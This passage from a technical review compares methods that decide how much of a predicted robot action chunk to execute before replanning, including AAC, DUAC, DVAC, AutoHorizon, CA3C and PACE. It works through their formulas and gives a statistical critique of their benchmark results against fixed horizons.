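Suppose a chunk has six actions with entropies 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4.

| h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of action h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
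| Running mean M(h) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Rise with one more action | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.3 | – |

The steepest rise comes after the third action, so the robot executes three actions and replans. AAC uses the 20 sampled chunks only to set this length, not to rank them or pick the best one.

AAC is much more sensitive to scatter in position or angle than to disagreement about when to grasp. Doubling the spread of the proposed shifts in all three directions raises the entropy by 3 log 2, or about 2.1. Disagreement over whether to close the gripper adds at most 0.69, when the samples split evenly.

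Liang and colleagues set the minimum length by how far the chunk moves the robot. They add up the net distance that the gripper travels, the net rotation, and 1 if the gripper opens or closes. The minimum is the smallest number of actions for which this sum exceeds 3. This guards against the repeated restarts described above, because a chunk that begins with a few tiny movements can't end until the arm has moved enough. But the arm also moves slowly when it lines up a grasp, so it needs more actions to reach the threshold. The minimum is therefore longest in the careful phases, where AAC is supposed to shorten the chunk.

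*PACE* uses AAC as a baseline on π0.5 with two-armed robots and computes the entropy over the six joint commands of each arm. It adds a millionth to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to keep the logarithm finite when the samples are identical.

### What moves the cut

The running mean after h + 1 actions is [h · M(h) + E(h + 1)] / (h + 1). The rise in step 6 is therefore

M(h + 1) − M(h) = [E(h + 1) − M(h)] / (h + 1).

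Adding a constant to every entropy raises E(h + 1) and M(h) equally, so their difference stays the same. For example, entropies of 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 11, 11, 11, 14, 14, 14 both lead to a cut after three actions. If the proposed shifts and rotations scatter ten times as widely at every step, each of the two entropies rises by 3 log 10, or 6.9, and the cut doesn't move. AAC therefore responds to how uncertainty changes along the chunk, not to its overall level. Liang and colleagues describe it as executing shorter chunks when entropy is high, but their formula does this only when high entropy comes with an early rise.

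This matters most at the next call. In the example, the robot has executed three actions and replans just as the uncertain stretch begins. If the new image doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the new entropies might be 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6. The steepest rise now comes after the fifth action, so the robot executes five actions while its samples disagree, after executing only three while they agreed.

Dividing by h + 1 favours early cuts. With entropies of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, the increase from 1 to 2 after the first action raises the running mean by 0.5. The larger increase from 2 to 5 raises it by only 0.39 because it comes after seven actions. AAC therefore picks h = 1, subject to the minimum length.

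Two common shapes, steady growth and flat entropy, give no clear cut. If entropy runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the running mean rises by exactly 0.5 at every step, so all cuts tie. They also tie if entropy is flat. Most software returns the first of several equal values, here h = 1, so the minimum length sets the chunk length. In practice, estimation noise would usually break the tie. For normally distributed samples, an entropy over three dimensions has a standard error of about 0.3 with 20 samples and about 0.9 with five. Because the same 20 chunks supply every step, the errors at neighbouring steps are correlated and partly cancel.

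AAC still seems to shorten chunks at sensible times in the one task that Liang and colleagues plot in detail, picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate. It tends to choose long chunks in the first 20 steps, while the gripper is far from the bowl. It tends to choose short ones around the grasp, from about step 30 to step 50, and long ones again while the arm carries the bowl.

### Against the best fixed horizon

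Liang and colleagues compared AAC with GR00T N1.5 at five fixed horizons. GR00T N1.5 predicts 16 actions and executes all 16 by default. The figures are success rates in percent, from 2,400 episodes per schedule on RoboCasa Kitchen and 2,000 on LIBERO.

| Schedule | RoboCasa Kitchen | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 47.0 | 90.2 |
| h = 4 | 56.2 | 92.6 |
| h = 8 | 61.2 | 94.7 |
| h = 12 | 60.2 | 94.2 |
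| h = 16 (default) | 59.7 | 94.1 |
| AAC | 62.0 | 95.0 |

AAC has the highest average on both benchmarks, but the margins are small. On RoboCasa it beats the default by 2.3 points and h = 8 by 0.8 points, or 20 episodes in 2,400. The standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points, so the advantage over h = 8 could easily be chance and the advantage over the default is borderline. On LIBERO it leads h = 8 by six episodes in 2,000, with a standard error of about 14 episodes.

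Two of the gains over the default that Liang and colleagues emphasise for AAC are smaller than the gains from h = 8. On LIBERO's long tasks, AAC raises the success rate from 88.8% to 92.8%, while h = 8 reaches 93.4%. On RoboCasa tasks that involve turning something, AAC raises it from 57.6% to 61.4%, while h = 8 reaches 62.6%. On LIBERO's goal suite, AAC scores 94.2%, below the default's 96.8%.

The per-task results in the supplement by Liang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed horizon is unsatisfactory, because the best one varies by task. Moving an object from the counter to a cabinet works best at h = 4 (68% success, against 57% at h = 16), while moving one from the counter to the sink works best at h = 16 (26%, against 10% at h = 4). If AAC adapted to each task, it should come close to the best fixed horizon for that task. However, it matched or beat the best of the five fixed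 horizons on only 5 of the 24 tasks, and h = 8 beat it on 14. Choosing the best fixed horizon for each task would give an average of 64.8%, against 62.0% for AAC. Part of that difference is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores from 100 episodes each tends to be too high. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that AAC has not reached the best performance on each task.

The number of samples hardly seems to matter. On LIBERO, success was 94.7% with 5 samples, 94.4% with 10, 95.0% with 20 or 30, and 95.5% with 40. The standard error of a difference is about 0.7 points, so the largest gap, between 10 and 40 samples, is about 1.6 standard errors. That is too small to clearly support Liang and colleagues' reading that success improves up to around 20 samples and then flattens out. The entropy estimate from five samples is also about three times as noisy as the one from 20, yet five samples did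 not do visibly worse, which suggests that exactly where the chunk is cut doesn't matter a great deal.

With π0.5 instead of GR00T, AAC raised success on LIBERO from 97.0% to 97.9%, which is 18 more successes in 2,000 episodes. In this test, Liang and colleagues compared AAC only with the plain policy, not with a range of fixed horizons.

The largest gain was on a real robot arm. Liang and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 on 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks and ran 20 trials per task with each schedule.

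| Task | Default | AAC |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a basket | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Press an emergency button | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Put a toy in a drawer and close it | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All three | 40 of 60 (67%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |

A difference of nine successes in 60 trials has a 95% interval from about zero to 30 percentage points. The demonstrations for the button task covered only the upper half of the table. Liang and colleagues report that AAC did better when the button lay slightly outside that area, and they show a case in which the default drove the gripper into the table while AAC stopped at the right height. They tried no shorter fixed horizon on the arm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting and how much from executing fewer than 16 actions. In simulation, the best of the five fixed horizons achieved about two thirds of AAC's gain over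 the default.

### Uncertainty around one trajectory

AAC counts a choice between two good routes as uncertainty. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Divergence-based Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Action Chunking (DUAC), which instead measures the uncertainty of a single chunk.

Near the end of denoising, at τ = 0.9, DUAC measures how the network's velocities change when the unfinished chunk is nudged slightly. Suppose the network allows only one final value, a*, for a number in the chunk that is currently x. The velocity must then be (a* − x)/(1 − τ) for the number to reach a* at τ = 1. Nudging x upward lowers the velocity by just enough to cancel the nudge by the end of denoising. If instead the velocity doesn't change, the nudge remains in the finished action, which means that several final values are still possible.

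Ben-Ami and colleagues turn this into a number with a formula that Xing and colleagues derived for flow-matching models in general. For action i, with D numbers per action,

U(i) = [(1 − τ)² / τ] · [D + (1 − τ) · T(i)].

T(i) is the rate at which each number's velocity changes as that number changes, summed over the D numbers in action i. In the certain case, each rate is −1/(1 − τ), so T(i) = −D/(1 − τ) and U(i) is zero. If every rate is zero, T(i) is zero and U(i) is 0.011 · D. U(i) estimates the total variance of action i across the finished chunks compatible with the unfinished one.

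Computing every reaction separately would be slow, so the software slightly shifts the whole chunk at once in a random direction and measures the response. Averaging over 40 random directions gives an estimate of T(i) for every action. The software then applies the same running mean, steepest rise and minimum length as AAC, with U(i) in place of the entropy.

The total variance of the sampled actions equals the average variance around each trajectory plus the variance between trajectories. Suppose the samples pass an obstacle 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right, half each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm around either route. The variance around a route is 0.25 cm², the variance between the routes is 25 cm², and the total is 25.25 cm². AAC's entropy reflects the total, so it jumps where the routes diverge. DUAC measures only the variance around a route, because by τ = 0.9 the side is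 already fixed in the unfinished chunk.

The two signals still mostly agree. At τ = 0.9, their correlation was 0.88 across whole chunks and 0.80 along the steps within a chunk. Ben-Ami and colleagues chose this τ partly because the agreement was strongest there.

AAC and DUAC behaved differently on a LIBERO task that asks the robot to put two moka pots on a stove. The robot may start with either pot, and AAC's entropy was much higher there than on the other long tasks, while DUAC's score rose only a little. In 100 attempts with each method, DUAC executed 8.8 actions per chunk on average and AAC 7.5, and DUAC made 15% fewer policy calls. Both succeeded 75% of the time, so AAC's extra replans used more computing time without changing the success rate.

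Four door tasks in RoboCasa, also with 100 attempts each, gave a less consistent picture.

| Task | AAC | DUAC |
|---|---|---|
| Open a single door | 50% | 52% |
| Open a double door | 36% | 62% |
| Close a single door | 73% | 83% |
| Close a double door | 35% | 37% |

The 26-point gap on opening a double door is far too large to be chance, and Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute it to replans that AAC makes because the doors can be opened in several valid ways. But closing a double door presumably offers the same choice of which door to start with, and the gap there is two points, smaller than for closing a single door. Something other than the choice of strategy must account for part of the difference.

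Like AAC, DUAC ignores the overall level of its uncertainty signal, because it cuts the chunk by the same steepest-rise rule. If every U(i) in a chunk were ten times as large, the robot would execute the same number of actions. Ben-Ami and colleagues show that DUAC's average score rises steadily as objects move away from their usual positions, while success falls from 99.6% to 10.2%, so the level carries information about whether the policy can handle the situation.

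### The same method in other hands

Ben-Ami and colleagues also reran AAC, and their results partly confirm and partly contradict the original ones. Both groups used the same public version of π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro. The table gives success rates in percent as the objects are shifted farther. The original test compared AAC with the plain policy, and the rerun compared it with a fixed horizon of 10, the full length of this model's chunks.

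| Shift | Plain policy, original | AAC, original | h = 10, rerun | AAC, rerun | DUAC, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | – | 89.8 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| 0.2 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| 0.3 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

Averaged over the three larger shifts, AAC scored 34.8% in the original test and 34.9% in the rerun. The baseline scored 30.9% originally and 33.0% in the rerun, so the gain shrank from 3.9 points to 1.9. Over all four shifts, the rerun averages were 47.2% for the fixed horizon, 48.7% for AAC and 49.2% for DUAC. If each average came from 2,000 episodes, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.3 points. The gains are largest at medium shifts, where the policy still succeeds fairly often. At the largest shift, all schedules stay near 10%. GR00T N1.5 copes worse with shifted objects. AAC raised its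 success rate from 11.3% to 17.9% at a shift of 0.2, but it stayed at zero at 0.4.

The result reversed on RoboCasa. Ben-Ami and colleagues used a public version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions, and ran 100 episodes on each of the 24 tasks.

| Schedule | Success | Mean h | Policy calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 25 | 51.8% | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| h = 50 | 49.8% | 50.0 | 9.7 |
| AAC | 47.1% | 26.8 | 18.4 |
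| DUAC | 52.3% | 29.6 | 16.2 |

AAC succeeded in 112 fewer episodes out of 2,400 than the fixed schedule of 25 actions per chunk, a difference of more than three standard errors. It executed slightly more actions per chunk on average and made about as many policy calls, so the average horizon can't explain the loss. The remaining explanation is when AAC replanned. Most of the loss came from pick-and-place tasks, where AAC's success rate was 51.2% against 58.8% for h = 25, and from doors and drawers, where it was 59.8% against 65.3%.

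Liang and colleagues found a small gain on the same 24 tasks, but with a different policy and chunks of 16 actions. Chunk length may matter because the rise in the running mean is divided by h + 1, so in a chunk of 50 actions, a large jump in entropy at step 40 has much less effect than a small increase in the first few steps. The minimum length also has a different effect on a policy that moves at a different speed. Neither group tested these explanations.

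DUAC's lead over h = 25 is 13 episodes, well within chance. Ben-Ami and colleagues also tried only two fixed horizons on RoboCasa, both long. Luo and colleagues found h = 10 better than h = 50 for 50-action chunks on a real arm, so the best fixed horizon may be below 25. DUAC's clearer advantage is that it matched h = 25 with 15% fewer policy calls.

A third benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the camera angle. The averages were 84.7% for h = 10, 84.6% for AAC and 85.1% for DUAC. AAC gained 2.6 points when the camera moved but lost 2.3 points when the robot started from a different pose, where one would hope extra replanning would help.

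### Computing time

AAC adds computing time because each call produces 20 chunks and the robot makes more calls. Ben-Ami and colleagues measured both effects on LIBERO-Pro with an Nvidia A100 processor.

| Schedule | Time per call | Calls per episode | Computing time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 10 | 68 ms | 22.2 | 1.5 s |
| AAC | 583 ms | 30.6 | 17.8 s |
| DUAC | 204 ms | 27.8 | 5.7 s |

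The last column is the product of the other two. An episode lasts about 230 actions, or 11.5 seconds at 20 actions per second. With AAC, a robot that waits for each computation would therefore stand still for longer than it moves, while with DUAC it would stand still for about a third of the episode.

AAC's calls are much slower here than the 106 milliseconds that Liang and colleagues measured on GR00T. The time per call probably depends on the implementation. All 20 chunks share the same images and instruction, so the large part of the network that processes these needs to run only once. *PACE* runs it once in its version of AAC. If each call took only 28% longer than generating a single chunk, as on GR00T, AAC would need about 2.7 seconds of computing per episode here instead of 17.8. Li and colleagues measured an intermediate slowdown on π0.5, where the wait for the first new action doubled.

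Even for the version that takes less compute, the gain has to be large enough to justify the extra calls. On LIBERO-Pro, AAC made 38% more calls than the fixed schedule and gained 1.5 points.

### Cutting where uncertainty crosses a threshold

A simpler rule does respond to the level of disagreement. The robot executes the chunk only up to the first step where the variance across samples exceeds a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this rule, called Uncertainty Proxy, in *VLA Knows Its Limits*. Uncertainty Proxy samples four chunks and executes their average. It served as a comparison for their own method, AutoHorizon, which uses the network's attention weights instead of samples.

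They ran it on π0.5 with chunks of 50 actions and thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Each figure below comes from 750 episodes. The random schedule draws a new horizon between 1 and 50 at every call. They searched for the best fixed horizon separately for each suite.

| LIBERO suite | Uncertainty Proxy, worst to best threshold | Random horizon | Best fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.5% to 94.9% | 82.8% | 96.4% (h = 5) |
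| Object | 82.0% to 89.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% (h = 13) |
| Goal | 84.4% to 87.7% | 85.3% | 93.9% (h = 15) |
| Long tasks | 68.9% to 79.2% | 83.3% | 91.9% (h = 15) |

Uncertainty Proxy did worse than the best fixed horizon on every suite at every threshold. On the long tasks, it trailed by nearly 13 points even at its best threshold. On two suites it did worse than picking the horizon at random. It was also sensitive to the threshold. On RoboTwin's stapler-pressing task, success was 40% at a threshold of 0.01 and 72% at 0.05, which matched the best fixed horizon.

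The averaging may be as much at fault as the threshold. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, all four samples choose the same side in only one of eight calls. Otherwise the average falls between the two routes, possibly on the obstacle. A low threshold ought to end the chunk before the routes are far apart, but it also shortens all the other chunks, and Wang and colleagues describe no minimum length for this rule. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the threshold, and a version that executed one of the four chunks unchanged might do better.

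Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, tried a smooth version of the same idea with a small policy that has fewer than 20 million trainable parameters. The uncertainty doesn't come from sampled actions here. Five small networks each predict an internal summary of the next image, and the signal σ is how much their predictions differ. The policy produces chunks of 16 actions, and the robot executes

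h = max(4, ⌊16 · exp(−β · σ)⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and β sets how strongly uncertainty shortens the chunk. Lee also smooths σ so that the horizon shrinks at once when uncertainty rises and recovers gradually afterwards.

Lee compared two values of β with three fixed horizons on LIBERO's long tasks. All five settings used the same trained policy and the same 200 starting positions.

| Schedule | Successes | Rate |
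|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 32 of 200 | 16.0% |
| h = 4 | 52 of 200 | 26.0% |
| h = 8 | 67 of 200 | 33.5% |
| Adaptive, β = 40.4 | 61 of 200 | 30.5% |
| Adaptive, β = 1 | 80 of 200 | 40.0% |

In the row with β = 1, the horizon never changed, because the signal was so small that the formula always gave 15 actions. A σ of 0.034, for example, gives 16 · exp(−0.034) = 15.5, which rounds down to 15. Lee then set β to 40.4, so that the most uncertain tenth of the steps would get the minimum of four actions. The horizon then varied, and success fell to 30.5%, slightly below the result for a fixed horizon of 8. That difference is only six episodes and means little. Compared with the 15-action horizon, the new setting succeeded in 19 fewer episodes, a difference of about two standard errors.

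Lee concludes that the results do not support adaptive execution in this setting, and suspects that a robot that replans often keeps switching between different valid versions of the same movement because each new chunk starts from fresh noise. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The policy is also far weaker than the others in this section and comes from a single training run, and Lee didn't tune β for success. Success rose with every longer horizon, so any rule that shortens the chunk with this policy has to replan at the right moments to overcome that disadvantage.

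## Other signals for how much of a chunk to execute

Drawing many chunks at every call takes computing time, and their spread doesn't distinguish between several good alternatives and uncertainty. Other methods choose the execution horizon from the denoising steps of a single chunk, the network's attention weights, the sensitivity of the actions to the observation, predicted futures, or the speed of the planned motion. Planned speed has nothing to do with uncertainty, yet choosing the horizon from it worked better than both AAC and the attention-based method in a test on 50 tasks.

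### Fluctuation during denoising

A flow-matching policy such as π0.5 turns noise into a chunk in about ten steps. At each step, the software can also estimate the finished chunk by assuming that the numbers keep moving at their current velocity. In the notation used for π0 above, the estimate is

z = A(τ) + (1 − τ) · v(A(τ), o).

*Denoising Tells When to Replan* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Denoising-Variance Adaptive Chunking (DVAC), which measures how much this estimate, z, changes across denoising steps. If the network has learned only one possible action for a situation, z equals that action at every step. When several actions are possible, the velocity changes as denoising settles on one of them, and z changes too.

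DVAC keeps the last five estimates. For each future action, it computes the variance of each of the action's numbers across the five estimates and sums these variances into a score V. For a single number, estimates of 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 4.0 have a variance of 0.004, while 4.0, 4.6, 3.8, 4.4 and 4.2 have a variance of 0.08. The robot executes the chunk up to the first action whose V exceeds a threshold, and always executes at least one action. The threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations of all the V scores from the last five policy calls. DVAC needs no extra run of the network, because the policy already computes the velocities.

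Feng and colleagues also prove that, if the velocities vary smoothly, the error from using ten discrete steps instead of following the exact path is at most proportional to the square root of V. The bound covers only this numerical error, and the exact path can still lead to a bad action.

The moving threshold makes DVAC respond to changes in V more than to its level. If every V suddenly rises tenfold, the next few chunks are short. After five calls the threshold has also risen tenfold, and the chunks return to their usual length even though the policy is no more certain. However, constant thresholds worked worse on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot follows five instructions in a row. The robot completed 3.6 to 3.7 instructions on average with constant thresholds, 3.9 when it always executed the whole five-action chunk, and 4.0 with DVAC.

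On LIBERO, Feng and colleagues ran π0.5 with chunks of ten actions at every fixed horizon from 1 to 10, with 400 episodes per schedule. These are the most relevant results:

| Schedule | Success | Policy calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| h = 5 (their baseline) | 94.8% | 32.6 |
| h = 7 | 97.0% | 23.2 |
| h = 9 | 96.3% | 17.8 |
| h = 10 | 95.5% | 16.4 |
| DVAC | 98.0% | 18.6 |

The paper emphasises the gain over h = 5 and the 43% cut in policy calls. Compared with h = 7, DVAC succeeded in four more episodes out of 400, which is about one standard error, and made 20% fewer calls. DVAC and the baseline never both failed from the same starting position, which suggests that most failures here come from chance in a particular run rather than from scenes the policy can't handle.

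Feng and colleagues also list AutoHorizon at 96.1% and AAC at 95.0% in the same comparison. But AutoHorizon's four suite scores are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for GR00T N1.5, and 95.0% is AAC's published average for that policy. DVAC's score is for π0.5, so the comparison probably reflects differences between policies as well as between schedules.

The results on longer chunks are less favourable. With π0 and chunks of 50 actions, DVAC scored 63.7% on LIBERO, compared with 67.5% for h = 25, though it made about a quarter fewer calls. On 16 RoboTwin tasks, DVAC raised π0.5's success rate from 35.9% to 41.6%, but the baseline executed all 50 actions, which is a poor choice on that benchmark.

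On a real two-armed robot, DVAC succeeded in 65 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 58 for h = 15 and 36 for h = 40. The advantage over h = 15 could be due to chance, but DVAC also finished the tasks 14% to 20% faster.

In one LIBERO episode, V stayed low as the gripper approached an object, so the robot executed a long chunk, missed the grasp and ran out of time. Feng and colleagues found that in other failures, too, either the denoising was stable although the chunk was poor, or V rose only after the arm had drifted out of position.

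### Attention weights

The part of a VLA that produces actions represents each future action as a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Wang and colleagues found that all the actions in a π0.5 chunk draw on the images and the instruction with nearly identical weights. Among the actions themselves, the weights concentrate on the first and last actions of the chunk, stay high over a short stretch and then drop. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as marking the limit of what the policy can predict reliably.

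AutoHorizon turns this drop into a horizon:

1. It averages the weights between actions over all layers of the network.
2. For each action, it computes the average position in the chunk that the action draws on, and never lets this average decrease from one action to the next.
3. It finds the first action at which the average advances by less than 0.3 positions, leaving out the tenth of the actions whose weights are most diffuse.
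4. It rounds the average at that action down and adds one.

If the averages are 1.0, 2.1, 3.0, 3.6 and 3.7, the advance from one average to the next first falls below 0.3 at 3.7, so the robot executes four actions. AutoHorizon repeats the procedure backwards from the end of the chunk. If the two stretches together cover the chunk, the robot executes all of it. This usually happens with chunks of ten actions, where the full chunk is close to the best fixed horizon.

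The method adds almost no computing time, but it requires access to the network's internals. Its link to uncertainty is also indirect, because the weights describe how the network assembles a chunk, not how likely the chunk is to work.

With chunks of 50 actions, AutoHorizon beat the best fixed horizon for each LIBERO suite by 0.1 points on the spatial suite, 0.4 on objects, 0.5 on goals and 0.2 on long tasks, with a standard error of about one point. With GR00T N1.5, the margins were between 0.7 and 2.7 points. The comparison is strict because Wang and colleagues picked the best fixed horizons from their results on the same benchmark. AutoHorizon can therefore match a tuned fixed horizon without a search. On seven RoboTwin tasks it scored 85.1% on average, against 83.9% for the best fixed horizon on each task. Many of these scores were identical in all three repeats, so the repeats probably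 add little to the 100 trials per task.

Wang and colleagues also tested three pick-and-place tasks on a real arm, with ten trials per setting. They scored each trial by how many of four stages the robot completed. AutoHorizon scored 98%, 92% and 99% on the three tasks, compared with 97%, 81.5% and 97.5% for the best fixed horizons. With a fixed horizon of h = 5, the robot scored zero on putting a cube on a plate. They saw the robot hesitate at such short horizons, another case of the repeated restarts described earlier.

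*PACE* includes two independent tests of AutoHorizon. On 50 RoboTwin tasks, AutoHorizon scored 59.0%, against 57.8% for the best of three fixed horizons. With GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, it scored 94.9%, against 94.5% for the best of four fixed horizons.

### Sensitivity to the observation

Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, start from the cost of acting on an old image. The name comes from control theory and has nothing to do with attention weights. Spatial Attention measures how much the policy's action distribution would change if the observation changed slightly:

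S(o) = E[ ‖∇ log π(a | o)‖² ],

where π(a | o) is the probability density of action a given observation o, the gradient is with respect to o, and the average runs over actions drawn from the policy.

While the robot executes a chunk, the true situation drifts away from the image the chunk was based on. Park and colleagues model this drift as random, with a standard deviation of ε · t^γ after time t. The expected drop in the actions' log-likelihood under the policy's current distribution is then approximately ½ · S(o) · ε² · t^(2γ), where S(o) is the policy's sensitivity at observation o. For a fixed number of policy calls, the total drop is smallest when the robot replans at a rate proportional to S^(1/(2γ+1)). If the situation drifts like a random walk (γ = ½), the best replanning rate doubles when the sensitivity is four times as high.

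In practice, the robot adds each action's S^(1/(2γ+1)) to a running total and replans when the total passes a constant, so it executes less of a chunk when S is high throughout. By contrast, the absolute level of the signal doesn't affect AAC, and DVAC's threshold adjusts to it within a few calls.

This measure and action entropy can lead to opposite decisions about when to replan. Suppose the policy's action follows a normal distribution whose mean moves 1 cm when the target moves 1 cm. If the standard deviation s doesn't depend on the observation, S is proportional to 1/s². With s at 2 cm while the arm approaches a peg and 0.2 cm while it inserts a part, S is 100 times as high during the insertion, which favors replanning sooner. But the samples also agree most closely there, so a method based on their spread would replan least often. Even when the policy is very certain about its action,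 it can need a fresh image because a small error in the target's position makes that action wrong.

The measure requires training several extra networks, though the policy itself stays unchanged. A generative policy doesn't provide its own log-likelihood, so Park and colleagues train two networks on the demonstrations and take the difference of their outputs. For camera images, they also train an encoder that compresses each image. Another network forecasts S for the rest of the chunk, because the robot can't compute S from images it hasn't taken yet.

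They tested the method on four Robomimic tasks, with four ways of sampling actions. For each task, they adjusted the constant until the average execution horizon matched that of a fixed schedule, which was 16 actions on the two simple tasks and 32 on the two precise ones. Success barely improved on lifting a cube and moving a can because it was already high, but it rose by 5 to 7 points on Square and by 10 to 19 points on Tool Hang.

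When the simulator moved the object away from the approaching gripper, the gains ranged from zero to 16 points. On a real arm that had to grasp a cube on a moving slider, successes rose from 21 to 46 out of 50 trials, with an average horizon of 8.3 actions compared with a fixed 8.

Because both schedules made about the same number of calls, the gains must come from when the robot replanned. But Park and colleagues compared their method with only one fixed horizon per task, and 32 actions is four times what Diffusion Policy executes by default. A shorter fixed horizon might have achieved part of the gain, but with more calls. They attribute the fixed schedule's failures on the moving cube to chunks that were too long, which a fixed horizon below 8 would also have shortened. They have not tried the method on datasets as large as those used to train VLAs.

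### Disagreement between horizons and between futures

As Park and colleagues describe it, the policy in *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts actions at several horizons and combines them into one fused prediction. At each step of the chunk, the method measures how far the separate predictions lie from the fused one. The robot executes actions until this disagreement exceeds a threshold based on the first few steps. The method isn't a simple addition to an existing policy, because the policy must be built to predict at several horizons.

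The threshold depends on the early steps, so a chunk with strong disagreement from the start gets a high threshold and may still run for a long time. Park and colleagues object that the measure is a heuristic that hasn't been proven optimal, and that the work doesn't consider disturbances.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, argue that disagreement between actions is the wrong thing to measure, because different motions can lead to the same result and almost identical motions near a contact can lead to different ones. Their method, CA3C, samples several chunks and passes each to a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change under those actions. The world model predicts compressed descriptions of future images and uses the same random noise for every chunk, so the predictions differ only because of the actions.

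For each future step, CA3C divides the variance between the candidates' futures by the average squared change from the present scene. This ratio, from 0 to 1, is the share of the predicted change that depends on which candidate the robot executes. It stays low if all candidates move the arm a long way but in similar ways.

CA3C then fits two curves to the ratio along the chunk, a straight line and a line that bends upward at one step. It chooses between them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises additional parameters. With ten future steps, it chooses the bent line only if that line reduces the squared error by at least 37%. In that case, the robot executes the chunk up to the bend. Otherwise, it executes the longest chunk allowed, even if disagreement grows steadily from the start. CA3C also picks the candidate whose predicted future is closest to the average.

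CA3C only partly solves the problem of two good routes, because it compares the predicted futures step by step. An arm that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right produce different predicted scenes until the routes meet again. The method also needs a trained world model, which Li, Wang and colleagues adapted to each benchmark with 60,000 training steps. It must run this model for every candidate at each call.

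On 24 tasks from LIBERO-Plus with changed object layouts or starting poses, CA3C raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7 from 45.8% to 79.0%, of π0 from 67.9% to 77.7%, and of π0.5 from 88.1% to 93.5%. The experiments also included π0.5 with several fixed horizons and with only CA3C's horizon rule. The counts below are out of 480 episodes.

| Schedule | Successes |
|---|---|
| h = 4 | 428 |
| h = 5 (default), two runs | 418 and 423 |
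| h = 8 | 446 |
| h = 10 | 446 |
| CA3C, horizon rule only | 438 |
| CA3C, full method | 449 |

The full method succeeded in three more episodes than the best fixed horizons, which is less than the difference between the two runs of the default. The horizon rule alone did worse than h = 8. So a longer fixed horizon was enough to get almost all of the reported gain for π0.5. The sweep covers only π0.5, so it doesn't show whether a better fixed horizon would also explain the much larger gain for GR00T. On RoboCasa Kitchen, the three policies gained between 2.8 and 3.4 points over their defaults, about one standard error each.

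### Low-speed valleys

People usually slow down before they grasp, release or align something, and speed up afterwards. A policy that imitates them predicts chunks with the same pattern. PACE (Phase-Aware Chunk Execution) replans at the slow points, which it calls valleys.

PACE computes the speed of each arm from the differences between consecutive joint commands, smooths the curve, and looks for valleys (local minima) at least ten steps apart. A valley counts only if the speed first rises enough above its value at the start of the chunk and then falls far enough. For example, if the speeds are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the valley is at 0.3, the rise is 0.8 and the fall is 0.7. PACE compares the smaller of the rise and the fall with a threshold. It sets the threshold from 50 demonstrations of the task, so that 95% of the slowdowns in them would pass. With two arms, the earliest valley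 that passes in either arm ends the chunk. If no valley passes, the robot executes the whole chunk.

Requiring speed to rise first protects against repeated restarts. After the robot replans in a valley, the next chunk begins slowly, and no new valley can count until the arm has accelerated. The robot therefore executes the rest of the pause and the movement that follows as one unit. However, if a chunk begins at full speed and only slows down, the rise is zero, and PACE does not count the slowdown.

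The calculation takes 0.06 milliseconds, compared with about 130 milliseconds for one call of GR00T N1.7. It doesn't need samples or access to the network.

*PACE* tested the method with π0.5 on 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 900 episodes per task and a policy fine-tuned separately for each.

| Schedule | Average success |
|---|---|
| h = 5 | 48.8% |
| h = 25 | 57.8% |
| h = 50 | 53.4% |
| AutoHorizon | 59.0% |
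| AAC | 59.1% |
| PACE, one threshold for all tasks | 62.4% |
| PACE, one threshold per task | 64.2% |

PACE's 6.4-point lead over h = 25 has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 8.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the lead comes from variation between tasks. Choosing the best of the three fixed horizons for each task would give an average of 62.6%. PACE did better than that choice on 31 tasks and worse on 19. It scored 47.8% on stamping a seal, where h = 5 reached 67.4%, and 45.0% on opening a microwave, where h = 50 reached 60.3%.

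The paper's experiments on six of the tasks also covered every fixed horizon from 1 to 50. The table compares PACE with the best of these and with a constant horizon equal to PACE's average on each task.

| Task | Best constant | Constant at PACE's average | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up two bottles | 56.7% (h = 14) | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Grab a roller | 97.7% (h = 7, 9 or 32) | 96.0% | 98.6% |
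| Place one object to the right of another | 53.3% (h = 11) | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Empty a small bin into a big one | 90.3% (h = 37) | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Put bottles in a dustbin | 88.7% (h = 18) | 87.0% | 88.9% |
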